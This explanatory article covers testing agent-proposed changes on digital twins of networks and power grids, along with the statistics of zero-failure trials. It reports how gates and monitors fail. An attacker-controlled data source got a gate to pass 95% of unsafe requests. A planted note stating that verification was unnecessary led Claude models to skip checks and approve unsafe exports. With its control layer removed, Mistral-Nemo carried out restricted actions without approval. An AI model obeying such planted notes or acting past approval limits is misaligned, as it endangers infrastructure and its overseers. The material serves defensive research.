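Aether's precision of 0.64 is only modestly better than the 0.5 that a gate would score by blocking every change, since half of the changes were faulty. The figures imply that Aether also blocked slightly more than half of the sound changes.

The developers attribute many of these false alarms to broad test plans, which included tests that needed data the map didn't have. The map's format, OpenConfig, often has several places for the same fact. The query agent tended to look in an empty one and not try the others, so a test for a route could fail even though the route existed. Other tests failed because the executor gave a tool the wrong parameters.

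The main-fault precision of 0.89 leaves out most of these errors. An engineer testing a new change does not know in advance which test will matter, so they have to investigate every failure. The lower figure therefore better reflects what using Aether would be like.

Most of the misses came from the router-maintenance scenario, where Aether let the faulty change through four times in ten. A backup path carries traffic only after the main path goes down, so tests of the network in its normal state can't reveal an error there. The developers included the scenario because such errors can stay hidden in real networks until an emergency. The planner tends to leave out tests for less common problems, which may explain the low score.

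### Two outages at Swisscom

The collaboration began after a routine configuration change at Swisscom passed all the standard lab tests and then disrupted service, according to Outshift by Cisco, the company's unit for new technologies. The developers later replayed two past outages on a laboratory replica with 25 routers and more than 30,000 lines of configuration. The replica had fewer devices than the live network, but the developers report that it kept the same architecture, protocols and policies.

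A routing loop caused the first outage. Swisscom's network had two separate areas that used IS-IS, a protocol for sharing routes between routers inside one organization. Border routers passed routes from each area to the other. Routers can normally identify such routes as coming from elsewhere, but the faulty change labelled them as internal. Each area then accepted its own routes back from the other as if they were new, and packets could circle between the two.

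The second outage involved route summarization, in which a router announces one short prefix instead of many longer ones. Engineers configured an existing summary on a new router that had routes to different destinations. The core routers then had two equally good routes for the summary and split the traffic between them. Half of the flows went to the new router, which dropped them because it had no route to their destinations.

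A generic connectivity test, which sends packets to one address and waits for a reply, would miss this black hole half the time. Routers usually choose between equal paths by a calculation on the packet's header, so all packets of a flow take the same path. A test flow has an even chance of taking the working path and passing. Repeating the test doesn't help, because identical headers lead to the same choice. Ten flows with different headers would all take the working path only about once in 1,000 attempts, but whoever writes the test has to think of varying the headers. Aether's planner used the purpose of the change to write more specific tests, which checked, for example, whether the routers announced the exact summary and whether they had stopped announcing the longer prefixes.

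In *Aether*, the system blocked the faulty change in every run of both replays. Precision was 57% for the loop and 90% for the black hole, or 100% for both if only the test for the main fault counts. If the runs were split equally between sound and faulty versions, Aether blocked the sound version in the loop replay about three times in four. The developers describe this as caution, since the agents treated ambiguous behaviour as a risk. Outshift reports that all tests passed after the engineers corrected the change. That may describe a single demonstration, whereas the precision figures come from repeated runs.

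The developers also compared each test plan with a list of requirements that network experts had drawn up using the incident reports. On average, the plans covered 91.7% of the requirements for the loop and 95.6% for the black hole. A quarter of the plans for the loop left out the test of end-to-end connectivity, and 11% of those for the black hole didn't check that certain routes were absent. The faults were still caught because other tests in the same plans failed.

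A run took just under seven minutes on average. The verification tools used 55% of that time, and the query agent used about two thirds of the rest.

### Limits of the study

Aether's developers also designed the scenarios used to test it. Two of the eight, the loop between routing domains and the summarization black hole, contain the same types of fault as the two outages, so the replays of those outages add less independent evidence than they appear to. The developers had also extended Batfish to support the features involved in the outages, prefix summarization and route exchange between IS-IS processes. If a future fault involves a feature that Batfish doesn't support, such as those in Google's configurations, nobody will have extended the tool in advance to handle it.

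Replaying an outage with a known cause shows that the agents can find the fault when the copy can represent it. To learn how often the copy can represent faults, Swisscom could run Aether on upcoming changes, record its verdicts before deployment, and compare them with what happens. A 25-router replica also can't show how well the agents would handle the much larger map of the full network.

The study doesn't compare Aether with human testers on the same tasks or with its own tools used alone. An exhaustive comparison of paths before and after the change follows both branches wherever traffic splits, so it should find the lost flows in the second outage without a language model. The agents might still save the engineer from reading a long list of differences, but the experiment doesn't measure this. The developers say they could not compare Aether with Rela, the language for specifying intended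 differences, because no public datasets exist.

Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, because many of Aether's errors were failures to use tools correctly, and this skill varies greatly between models. In *NetConfArena*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) had agents configure emulated routers through the manufacturers' command lines. The routers or the test environment rejected 45.5% of the configuration and test actions by Qwen3-8B, a small model, but only 2% of those by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A newer model could therefore reduce Aether's false alarms considerably, though it wouldn't correct errors in Batfish or fill gaps in the map.

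One experiment compares tests written by agents with tests written by people, although these tests check whether router software follows a protocol's standard, rather than checking routing changes. In *Automated Network Protocol Testing with LLM Agents* (Wei, Chi and colleagues, 2025), agents read the standards for three routing protocols and wrote 4,632 tests. These covered 41 known bugs from the history of FRRouting, while China's standard test suites covered 11. A language model and then human reviewers judged which tests would expose which bugs. In one of these bugs, a timer stopped too early, so a router that had lost contact with its neighbour never closed the session.

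The human experts took 1.74 hours on average to write one test script and about 12 minutes to correct one that the agents had written. About 90% of the generated scripts passed a manual review. The result suggests that agents can think of more cases than a fixed human-written list contains, but it does not show that they would choose better tests than an engineer who knows the network and the planned change.

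### Agents that write the change

In *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) created 231 broken networks with 20 to 754 routers and up to eight simultaneous faults. Nine language models each had one attempt to repair each network's configurations, without trying out their edits. The best model fully repaired 25% of the networks, and the repairs often broke something that had worked before. The effect of an edit is hard to predict from its text. On average the faults changed less than 1% of the configuration lines, but in the worst case they violated about half of the network's requirements.

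In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), the same group then gave models a working copy to edit. An agent can look up configurations, edit them on the copy, and take up to 30 steps before submitting a repair. In one version of the experiment, the agent can also run a verifier based on Batfish at any time. The verifier lists the requirements the agent has restored, those still violated, and those its edits have newly broken. Another version uses the verifier only for the final scoring, so the comparison isolates the effect of letting the agent test its changes before submitting them.

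| Model | Verifier during the repair | Restored | Newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | no | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | yes | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | no | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | yes | 20.0% | 2.9% |

Both percentages are shares of the requirements violated at the start plus those that the repair broke. With the verifier, new damage fell by about 70% for GPT-5 mini and by about half for Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5 mini also restored less. Asadli and colleagues suggest that the feedback made it more cautious, but some of that drop may be chance. With the verifier and only 20 steps, it restored 42.7% and broke 0.9%, both slightly better than with 30 steps.

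The agents ran the verifier, Batfish, only two or three times per task, and they could ignore its results and submit a harmful repair. A gate that rejected every repair that newly broke a requirement would have reduced the measured damage to zero, because Batfish also calculates the final score. The gate would also have rejected some partial repairs that did more good than harm. Because Batfish both checks and scores the repairs, the experiment can't detect Batfish's own errors.

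Even checking only a configuration's syntax can help. In *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025), language models wrote configurations for a small data-centre network. Only a third had valid syntax at first. A verifier returned the errors to the model, which corrected 87.5% of them within five rounds. That would raise the valid share to about 92%. However, only 77% of the configurations that had gone through verification could be deployed without errors.

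*WirelessOpsAgent* (2026) measured the effect of removing another kind of safeguard in a wireless network, one that checks the agent's data and its authority to act before it acts. The unsafe-action rate was 0.078 with all the safeguards in place and about 0.69 with either of the two main ones removed. These safeguards do not try the action on a copy, so the result supports having checks before an agent acts but provides little evidence about the value of a trial.

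### Agents as judges of their own work

An agent with a working copy must also recognize when its change is finished. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, agents could run diagnostic commands on the emulated network as often as they liked within 20 turns. They then submitted the result, and hidden tests checked how the network behaved. The researchers ran 480 tasks with four models, each with and without extended reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro without extended reasoning did best, passing 85.2% of the tasks, while Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning passed 4.6%.

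Tests made up 52–59% of the DeepSeek models' configuration, testing and waiting actions, while Qwen3-8B put much more of its effort into edits. This doesn't prove that testing caused their better results, since the DeepSeek models also had more knowledge of the commands. The agents also misjudged when to submit their networks. With extended reasoning, Qwen3-8B submitted a faulty network in 46% of its runs. Without it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in only 3.3% of its runs, but in about 12% it ran out of turns without submitting a network that already passed every hidden test.

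The hidden tests check for unwanted effects only where the task explicitly forbids those effects. Liu and colleagues warn that a configuration could therefore pass every test and still leak routes or cut connections elsewhere.

In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) tested whether language models can judge evidence that others collect. Their system applies changes to emulated routers, queries the routers afterwards, and accepts the work only if the answers meet fixed rules and a language model also approves. Of 45 replayed changes, 32 succeeded and 13 failed, and the system judged all 45 correctly.

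The researchers then examined the language model's contribution separately. They took six valid evidence files and made 24 altered copies, each with one visible defect. Some contained an outdated snapshot or output from the wrong command. In others, a later observation contradicted an earlier one, or a monitoring tool's summary was presented as raw router output. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark each judged every file three times, and both accepted all 24 altered files. A simple program with rules for these defects rejected all 24 and accepted the six valid ones.

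This supports leaving such checks to conventional software, and it is relevant to Aether, whose executor interprets the results of its own tests. However, larger models might have noticed more. The program also had an advantage, because Zhang and colleagues wrote its rules for the four defects they had planted, and it can't recognize any others.

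## Experiments in which a simulated power grid must approve an action

In the last router experiment, a simple program with fixed rules judged evidence better than two language models did. Power grid researchers similarly divide the work between an agent, which proposes an action, and a conventional program, which calculates the action's physical effects on a copy of the grid before it reaches the equipment.

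Electricity spreads over all the lines open to it, so grid operators can only steer it indirectly, by switching lines on or off, raising one power station's output while lowering another's, or cutting the supply to some customers. Agents get much the same controls. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, describes an agent that can also adjust voltages. After each action, software recalculates the state of the grid, and the agent keeps acting until every value is within its limits or it runs out of rounds.

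The power-flow calculation starts from a map of the grid, the output of each generator and the demand at each node. A node, which engineers usually call a "bus", is a point where lines, generators or customers connect, such as a substation. The program calculates how much power each line carries and compares that with the line's limit.

### A check on three nodes

The simplest version is DC power flow. Grids use alternating current, so the voltage at each node rises and falls many times a second. Power flows from nodes where this cycle runs slightly ahead to nodes where it lags. The lead or lag is the voltage angle, θ, and DC power flow treats the flow on a line as proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends:

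flow from *i* to *j* = *b* × (θ*i* − θ*j*)

The constant *b* depends on the line. Suppose three identical lines connect three nodes in a triangle. A power station at node 1 produces 90 megawatts (MW), and customers at node 3 use all of it. Because the lines are identical, we can choose units in which *b* is 1. We can also set θ3 to 0, because only differences in θ matter.

Node 2 neither produces nor uses power, so whatever flows in must flow out. This gives θ1 − θ2 = θ2, so θ2 is half of θ1. The two lines that leave node 1 carry 90 MW in total, so (θ1 − θ2) + θ1 = 90. The solution is θ1 = 60 and θ2 = 30, so the direct line carries 60 MW and the other 30 MW goes through node 2.

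An agent now proposes to open line 1–2, perhaps so that a crew can repair it. With that line open, the direct line would carry all 90 MW. The copy lists the direct line's limit as 100 MW, so the action passes with 10 MW to spare. But because the day is hot, the direct line can safely carry only 85 MW, and it overloads by 5 MW when the operator opens line 1–2.

The copy had the wrong limit for one line, although the calculation and the invariant, "no line is overloaded", were correct. Such errors are common because a line heats up as it carries power and sheds less heat in warm air, so its true limit changes with the weather. Many grids use fixed or seasonal limits based on an assumed air temperature, according to *Docket No. RM20-16*, a staff presentation at FERC, the US energy regulator. These limits are usually too low, because the air is nearly always cooler than assumed, but they are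 sometimes too high. PJM's *Order 881 Update* (2023), from a large US grid operator, warns of reliability and safety problems when the air is hotter than assumed. FERC's rule requires near-term decisions to use limits based on the forecast temperature. With such a limit in the copy, the gate would have blocked the action.

The agent could then have looked for a safer plan. If it also cut demand at node 3 by 10 MW, the direct line would carry 80 MW. If it instead moved 30 MW of generation to a power station at node 2, the direct line would carry 60 MW and no customer would lose supply.

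### Agents that search for a safe action

In *Grid-Agent*, Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025) had language models search for plans of this kind. A planner receives a description of the grid and its current violations, and writes a list of actions. It is instructed to try switching first, then batteries, and to cut load only as a last resort. Another agent carries out the plan on a separate copy of the grid. A validator reruns the power flow and checks whether the violations are gone and whether new ones have appeared. If the plan hasn't helped, the system restores the earlier state and the planner tries again.

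The researchers tested six models on three standard grids with 14 to 69 nodes. The hardest cases had up to 29 violations at once, or a fault that cut off 13 nodes. Four models solved every case, and the fastest of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, took less than six seconds on average. The two smallest models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 nano, solved 63% and 44% of the cases.

These figures measure how well the models find actions that satisfy a power-flow program. The experiment used only a simulated grid, so it did not test whether plans that passed there would also work on real equipment. Zhang and colleagues describe the system as an exploration, not a finished product.

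### TwinGridShield

Rafy's *TwinGridShield* (August 2026) describes a gate between an agent and the grid's controls. The gate is meant partly to protect against instructions hidden in work orders or other documents the agent reads. It checks only the effect of the proposed action, not the agent's reasons for it.

The agent has no direct access to the controls. It must submit one action in a fixed format: open a named line, set a generator's output, cut a given share of the load at a node, or do nothing. The gate applies the action to a snapshot and solves the DC power flow. It releases the action only if all of these invariants hold:

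- The grid stays in one piece and the calculation has a solution.
- No line carries more than its limit.
- Every generator stays within its range.
- The load cuts stay within a total limit and a stricter one for critical customers.

If any of them fails, the gate does nothing to the grid, lists the violated invariants and alerts a human operator.

Rafy tested this on a standard grid with 14 nodes, five generators and 20 lines. The standard data contain no suitable line limits, so Rafy set each limit at 135% of the line's normal flow or 25 MW, whichever was higher. A random source configured by Rafy, rather than a language model, picked the proposals from a list of possible actions. In 500 trials that represented an agent under attack, it picked an unsafe action with a probability of 0.84, which produced 421 unsafe proposals. That count therefore doesn't show how often a real agent would follow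 a hidden instruction.

A system without a gate would have carried out all 421 unsafe actions, and so would one that checked only their format. A filter that looked for suspicious phrases let 210 through, partly because the experiment included such phrases in only two of its four simulated kinds of attack. TwinGridShield released none of the 421 and blocked no safe action. It made nearly every decision in less than half a millisecond.

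Rafy used the same snapshot, DC model, line limits and invariants to label an action as unsafe and to decide whether to release it, so only a programming error could have produced a different result. In the three-node example, this method would label opening line 1–2 as safe and the gate would release it, so the experiment would record no mistake even though a line overheated. Rafy acknowledges that the result verifies only that the software follows its own rule. The same restriction applies to the statistical upper bound of 0.76% that Rafy gives for the zero result.

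Rafy therefore ran another experiment, changing the numbers in the simulated grid but not in the copy. The table gives the share of truly unsafe actions that the gate released.

| Difference between copy and grid | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand at each node differs at random by up to this much | 1.94% | 4.02% | 5.63% |
| Every line's true limit is this much lower than listed | 10.24% | 16.85% | 30.09% |

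Wrong line limits do more damage than random errors in demand because the limits all err in the same direction. Demand errors partly cancel out, since a line that serves several nodes may carry more than expected for one and less for another. In the three-node example, the hot day creates a 15% error in one limit. With a 20% error, Rafy excluded 159 of 1,000 trials because the lower limits made the grid unsafe before any action.

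The gate blocked no safe action at any level of mismatch. For the line limits this was inevitable, because the true limits were lower than the listed ones, so any flow above a listed limit was also above the true one. Rafy didn't test listed limits that are lower than the true ones, which would cause false alarms. The FERC staff describe this as the more usual situation.

Rafy suggests safety margins as one remedy. If the gate in the three-node example allowed only 80% of the listed limit, it would block the 90 MW flow and prevent the overload. It would also block the same action on a cool day, when the line can easily carry 90 MW.

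### Effects that a power-flow check misses

DC power flow assumes normal voltage at every node, so it can't detect a voltage problem. Voltage was central to the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel, which blamed a combination of factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control. Voltages rose quickly, generators disconnected one after another, and the grid collapsed, a sequence that a check of line flows alone would not have represented.

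*Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) uses more detailed calculations, arranging four of them in order. The system assesses requests to connect new power plants or large customers, and a language model decides which tools to run.

| Stage | What the program examines | Default condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| AC power flow | Steady flows and voltages | Voltages within 5% of normal, no line above 100% of its limit |
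| Single outages | The grid after losing each piece of equipment in turn | No new failures, with voltages allowed to vary by 10% and lines to reach 110% |
| Transient stability | The first ten seconds or so after a short circuit | The generators stay in step with each other |
| Electromagnetic screening | Whether the grid at that point is strong enough for the new plant | The grid's short-circuit power is at least three times the plant's size |

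The system uses the last two stages only if the user has enabled them, and only for equipment that connects through power electronics, such as solar farms and batteries.

In the three-node example, opening line 1–2 would fail the single-outage stage even on a cool day, when it passes the basic check. Before the change, the grid can survive the loss of the direct line if the lines through node 2 also have a limit of 100 MW, because they can then carry all 90 MW. After the operator opens line 1–2, the direct line is the only connection between the power station and its customers, so they lose all their power if it fails.

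A detailed model can still be wrong. In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) simulated a blackout in western North America using the region's standard model, and the results did not match the recordings. They had to add to the model and correct its data before the simulation came close. Planners had been using the earlier model to judge what the grid could withstand, so a change that passed in it might have failed in reality. According to CIGRE US National Committee's *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015), the outage affected more than seven million people, and the region then introduced regular tests of power plants to keep its models accurate.

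EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) warns that rapid switching can outpace the control-room programs that simulate possible failures. These programs typically run every five or ten minutes, or when an event or an operator triggers them. The review counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage control on the morning of the Iberian blackout. (EPRI is a US research institute, and two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review.) An agent can switch faster than a person, so its gate would have to test every action on a fresh snapshot and wait for the grid to settle before allowing the next. TwinGridShield tests each action separately, and Rafy lists harmful sequences of actions among the cases the study didn't cover.

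### When the agent and the gate share false measurements

In the three-node example, the agent and the gate both used 100 MW as the line's capacity. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, November 2026) examines this situation experimentally. If an agent and a gate use the same data, an error in the data affects both, and the gate's approval adds no evidence that the data are right.

Xia simulated a local grid with 123 nodes and 26 solar installations. One simulation served as the true grid, which neither the proposer nor the gate had access to. After each decision, a hidden evaluator calculated the outcome on the true grid. The operator's copy was a separate model based on records and imperfect measurements, so the gate could make mistakes, which was not possible in the matched test of TwinGridShield.

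Each request asked the operator to let a few solar installations export more power. Extra exports raise the local voltage, and a request counted as safe if every voltage stayed within 5% of normal. Xia designed all 1,654 requests to bring the voltage close to the upper limit, about half of them just below it and half above.

The ordinary gate ran a full AC power flow and tested whether the measurements were consistent with each other. With untampered data, it approved 3% of the unsafe requests and rejected 3% of the safe ones. When an attacker controlled the data from the solar installations, it approved 95% of the unsafe requests. Local grids have few sensors, so there are few other readings to check a false one against.

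Safety margins helped little. With a margin of 0.5%, the gate still approved 71% of the unsafe requests and rejected about half of the safe ones. With a margin of 1%, it approved 22% of the unsafe requests and none of the safe ones. Requesting the solar installations' readings again was nearly useless, because the attacker also controlled the repeated readings.

To fix this, Xia gives the gate evidence from a source the attacker doesn't control. The gate reads up to four smart meters, chosen from the places where the action should have the largest effect. It adds the predicted rise in voltage to each reading and rejects the request if any total is above the limit. Otherwise, it grants a quarter or half of the request and checks whether the voltages change as predicted before granting the rest. This reduced the share of unsafe requests approved from 95% to 3.1%.

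The gate also rejected 22% of the safe requests. That is a high rate, but all of these requests were within 1% of the limit, and Xia reports that the meter check almost never rejects requests further from it. An operator could therefore take the extra readings only for requests close to the limit.

How many unsafe requests the gate approved also depended on how it used the readings. A grid operator normally combines all measurements into one estimate of the grid's state. When Xia added the smart-meter readings to that estimate, the gate approved 32% of the unsafe requests, compared with 8% when it checked the same readings directly against the limit. Xia tuned both methods to reject the same share of safe requests. In the combined estimate, the false data outweighed most of the correction from the meters.

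Xia next let the attacker adapt to the new gate and found that the gate still used the suspect data to predict the rise in voltage. Xia then replaced that input with the operator's own settings. Adapted attacks still got the corrected gate to approve 20% of the unsafe requests, compared with 78% for the combined estimate.

Errors in the operator's records were harder to catch, even without an attacker. Local grids usually deliver power over three circuits, called phases, and the records sometimes assign a solar installation to the wrong one. In such cases, the ordinary gate approved 42% of the unsafe requests and the new gate approved 12%. The meters' own phase labels come from the same records, so a wrong label affects both the prediction and the reading used to check it.

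### Language models with access to independent readings

Xia also tested three of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, as the agents deciding on requests. They could use the operator's copy and read the smart meters, but nobody told them about a gate. A simple script that trusted the copy carried out every unsafe request under attack, while the models caused no violation in 174 unsafe requests. They read the meters in at least 89% of all cases, noticed that the readings were higher than the estimate, and reduced the request, refused it or passed it to a human.

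Xia weakened this caution just by adding a note to the data stating that verification was unnecessary. Haiku then approved two unsafe requests without reading any meter, and Sonnet approved one after reading meters in the wrong places. With wrong phase labels and no note, Haiku caused four violations in 23 unsafe requests, Sonnet caused one and Opus caused none. Xia applied the independent gate to all of these decisions, and it prevented seven violations and caused none. The models also granted only 68% to 76% of the exports that would have been safe.

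In a later test, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool, and Haiku did so in 93% of cases and Sonnet in 100%. Making the call compulsory didn't reduce violations. Haiku had 10 violations in 164 unsafe cases when the call was voluntary and 12 when it was compulsory, while Sonnet had 11 and 14. In nearly all of these violations, the gate had approved the harmful action. Once an agent uses a check almost every time, the operator gains more by improving the evidence the check relies on than by enforcing its use. The reason to require the check is to cover the exceptions, such as when Haiku skipped the meters because of a note.

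### Human approval in a transmission control room

Human approval is another kind of independent check. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (September 2026), Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos connected language models to a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. A control layer outside the model enforces four rules: the model can run only listed tools, it has a limited number of steps, it needs an operator's approval for certain actions, and every number in its answer must come from a tool's result or from the request.

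Four models from different developers each attempted 118 tasks three times, for a total of 1,416 runs. The tasks included false claims of authority, instructions hidden in data and attempts to reuse an old approval. All four rules held in every run where they applied. The models completed 90% to 94% of the tasks.

The researchers then removed the layer and repeated the tasks with one of the models, Mistral-Nemo. It carried out the restricted action in all 45 runs that should have needed approval, and the evidence fully supported the numbers in only 39% of its answers. The unauthorized actions show that the protection came from the layer, which is unsurprising because nothing else in the system could have stopped them.

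This gate holds restricted actions for approval but doesn't calculate whether they are safe for the grid. The restricted actions were simulations of line outages and two kinds of forecasting job, so no model tried to switch a real line. Because a program played the operator and approved the proposals, the experiment measures whether the system waits for approval, not whether human approval improves decisions. In three of 590 earlier runs, Mistral-Nemo proposed simulating the loss of one line when the request named two. The layer correctly held these proposals for approval, but an operator who didn't read them closely would have received results for an easier problem than the one requested.

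When a measurement is missing, the Greek twin reports the operating state as incomplete and never substitutes zero. If a power-flow calculation finds no solution, the twin reports the result as unavailable instead of counting zero violations. Otherwise, a failed calculation could look like a pass.

### When one agent builds the copy and makes the decisions

*Janus* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented in November, takes the opposite approach to missing data. In this system for wireless networks, a single agent both builds the digital twin and uses it to make decisions. When information about part of the network is late or missing, the agent writes a program to infer it from the data it already has. It then uses the completed twin to assign users to access points or choose routes through satellites.

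In a network of 50 nodes, this allowed the twin to be complete after 12 rounds of updates, compared with 16 when it had to wait for the data. After eight rounds, Janus had inferred as many as 19 of the 49 nodes then in the twin. Its accuracy stayed above 90% in networks of up to 200 nodes. In two other simulated networks, its decisions came within 5.42% and 10.53% of the best possible result, which a conventional optimization program had calculated.

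Hou and colleagues compared the twin with a simulated network whose true state they knew, so the comparison could have exposed errors in the twin. But they measured the twin's accuracy and the quality of its decisions in different experiments, so we don't know how often a wrong inference leads to a bad decision. Janus also has no separate gate. If the agent underestimates the distance to a node, it may choose a route that depends on that mistake, and a trial in the same twin would confirm the choice.

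Separating the agent from the copy doesn't solve this problem by itself. TwinGridShield is a separate program that no agent can alter, yet it released 30% of unsafe actions when the line limits were 20% too high. If two teams independently wrote power-flow programs for the three-node grid and both used the limit of 100 MW, both programs would approve the action. Separate software protects against programming mistakes and against an agent that tampers with its own test. To catch wrong data, the gate needs information from another source, such as a temperature forecast or a sensor that measures how far the line sags.

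In Xia's experiments, smart-meter data removed nearly all the false passes when the attacker controlled one data source and the meters used another. It removed about 70% of them when a phase label was wrong, because the meters shared that label. Before relying on a gate, an operator could list every input behind its decision, identify those that the agent also used or could have changed, and check them against other information.

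Benchmarks for grid agents have adopted part of this principle. In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), a hidden evaluator recalculates whether an agent's result is physically valid instead of relying on the agent's report. Evaluators can also be wrong. In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026), the software had passed its internal consistency checks, but there were some tasks that every agent failed, and investigating them exposed a bug in the evaluator. This method finds only bugs that make the evaluator reject valid results. If a bug makes it pass every agent, the results look like success and nobody has a reason to investigate.

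## What a number of passed trials shows

A door that jams once in 1,000 openings will usually get through 100 tests without jamming. So a change can pass every trial and still have a fault, and the rarer the fault, the more passes an operator needs to rule it out.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every trial has the same probability *p* of failing and that no trial affects another. One trial passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* trials in a row all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

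(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who have operated on more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

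After 500 passes, the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%. An operator needs about 30,000 passes without a failure to support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000. If one trial fails, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and the operator needs about 47,000 trials.

The bound is pessimistic, and the true rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the bound in later calculations out of caution can lead to worse decisions. It recommends stating what one knew before the trials and calculating with the whole range of possible rates. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. Suppose an operator tests five kinds of change 500 times each without a failure, and the live network will receive all five equally often. The average of the five bounds is 0.6%, but the 2,500 passes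 together support a bound of 0.12% on the overall rate.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. In the second Swisscom outage, 500 test packets with identical headers would have amounted to one trial, because they would all have taken the same path. If they had all arrived, the rule would have given a bound of 0.6% for a fault that affected half of the traffic.

The trials must also be run under the live world's conditions. Minecraft's verification mode runs a test 400 times, which gives a bound of 0.75% on the failure rate, but only under the test's conditions. If the surrounding chunks are always loaded, the passes provide no evidence about a door that someone opens from far away. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make the same point about software in general. The same operating system can be reliable at one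 site and unreliable at another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no method for converting the reliability figure for one site into a figure for the other.

Finally, the copy must accurately represent the shared world. More trials of TwinGridShield on its matching copy would have lowered the statistical bound, but they would not have shown how many unsafe actions it releases when the listed line limits are wrong.

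### Failure rates too low to test

Some shared systems need failure rates so low that no realistic number of trials can establish them. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a computer that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. If it only just meets this requirement, testing would take more than a million years on average to produce one failure. With 10,000 computers running in parallel, it would still take 114 years.

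A working copy can sometimes run faster than the live world, which helps if the live system makes few decisions. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, each test takes a tenth of a second, so testing a system that handles ten inputs a second takes the full million years, while testing one that handles one input a day takes only 1.3 years. They caution that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that testers must also work out whether each answer was right. *Aether* gives an average of 223 seconds per run for its eight scenarios. At that speed, 30,000 trials run one after another would take 77 days.

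Littlewood and Strigini calculate the chance that a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure will survive another *t* hours. For an observer who knows nothing else about the system, the chance is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of surviving another 9,000 is one in ten. To justify more confidence, the observer needs other evidence, such as a proof or a record of similar systems. However, Strigini notes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025) that expensive analyses claiming very low accident rates often turn out to be wrong.

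If a trial fails and engineers correct the agent or its instructions, the correction may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that only a long period without failures can restore confidence, so the operator can't simply add the trials passed after the correction to those passed before it.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. Human driving in the United States results in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, its developers would need 275 million miles without a death. To estimate the car's death rate to within 20%, they would need about 8.8 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, points out that 10,000 cars would need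 only six weeks, but that the cars would already be in widespread use if that many were on the road.

The robotaxi company Waymo has since come close to the shorter distance, with 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, but those miles included at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit them. The human benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, and counting this crash the same way raises the required distance to at least 435 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

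Waymo does have enough data on crashes that cause serious injury or death when they are counted together. Its cars had 0.01 of these crashes per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas, a statistically significant difference. Failure rates can be measured sooner when the failures are more common. A grid operator could similarly count the actions that bring a line close to its limit instead of waiting for overloads, but this count predicts overloads only if near-overloads and overloads have the same causes.

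### What one pass is worth

An operator deciding on one change has only one result. How much to trust it depends on how often the checks are wrong and on the base rate, the share of proposals that are faulty.

The Aether evaluation used equal numbers of sound and faulty changes. Out of 100 of each, Aether would block 94 faulty changes. Its precision of 0.64 means that 64% of the changes it blocks are faulty, so it would block about 147 changes in total, about 53 of them sound. The checks therefore let through 6% of faulty changes and about 47% of sound ones.

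In practice, far fewer than half of an agent's proposals may be faulty. If 5% are, 10,000 proposals divide as follows:

| | Passed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 30 | 470 | 500 |
| Sound | 4,465 | 5,035 | 9,500 |
| Total | 4,495 | 5,505 | 10,000 |

Of the 4,495 changes that pass, 30 are faulty, so a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 5% to about 0.7%. Only about 8.5% of the blocked changes are faulty, so an engineer would have to investigate about 12 of them to find one fault.

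Bayes' rule gives the same result for any base rate:

odds of a fault after a pass = odds before × (share of faulty changes that pass ÷ share of sound changes that pass)

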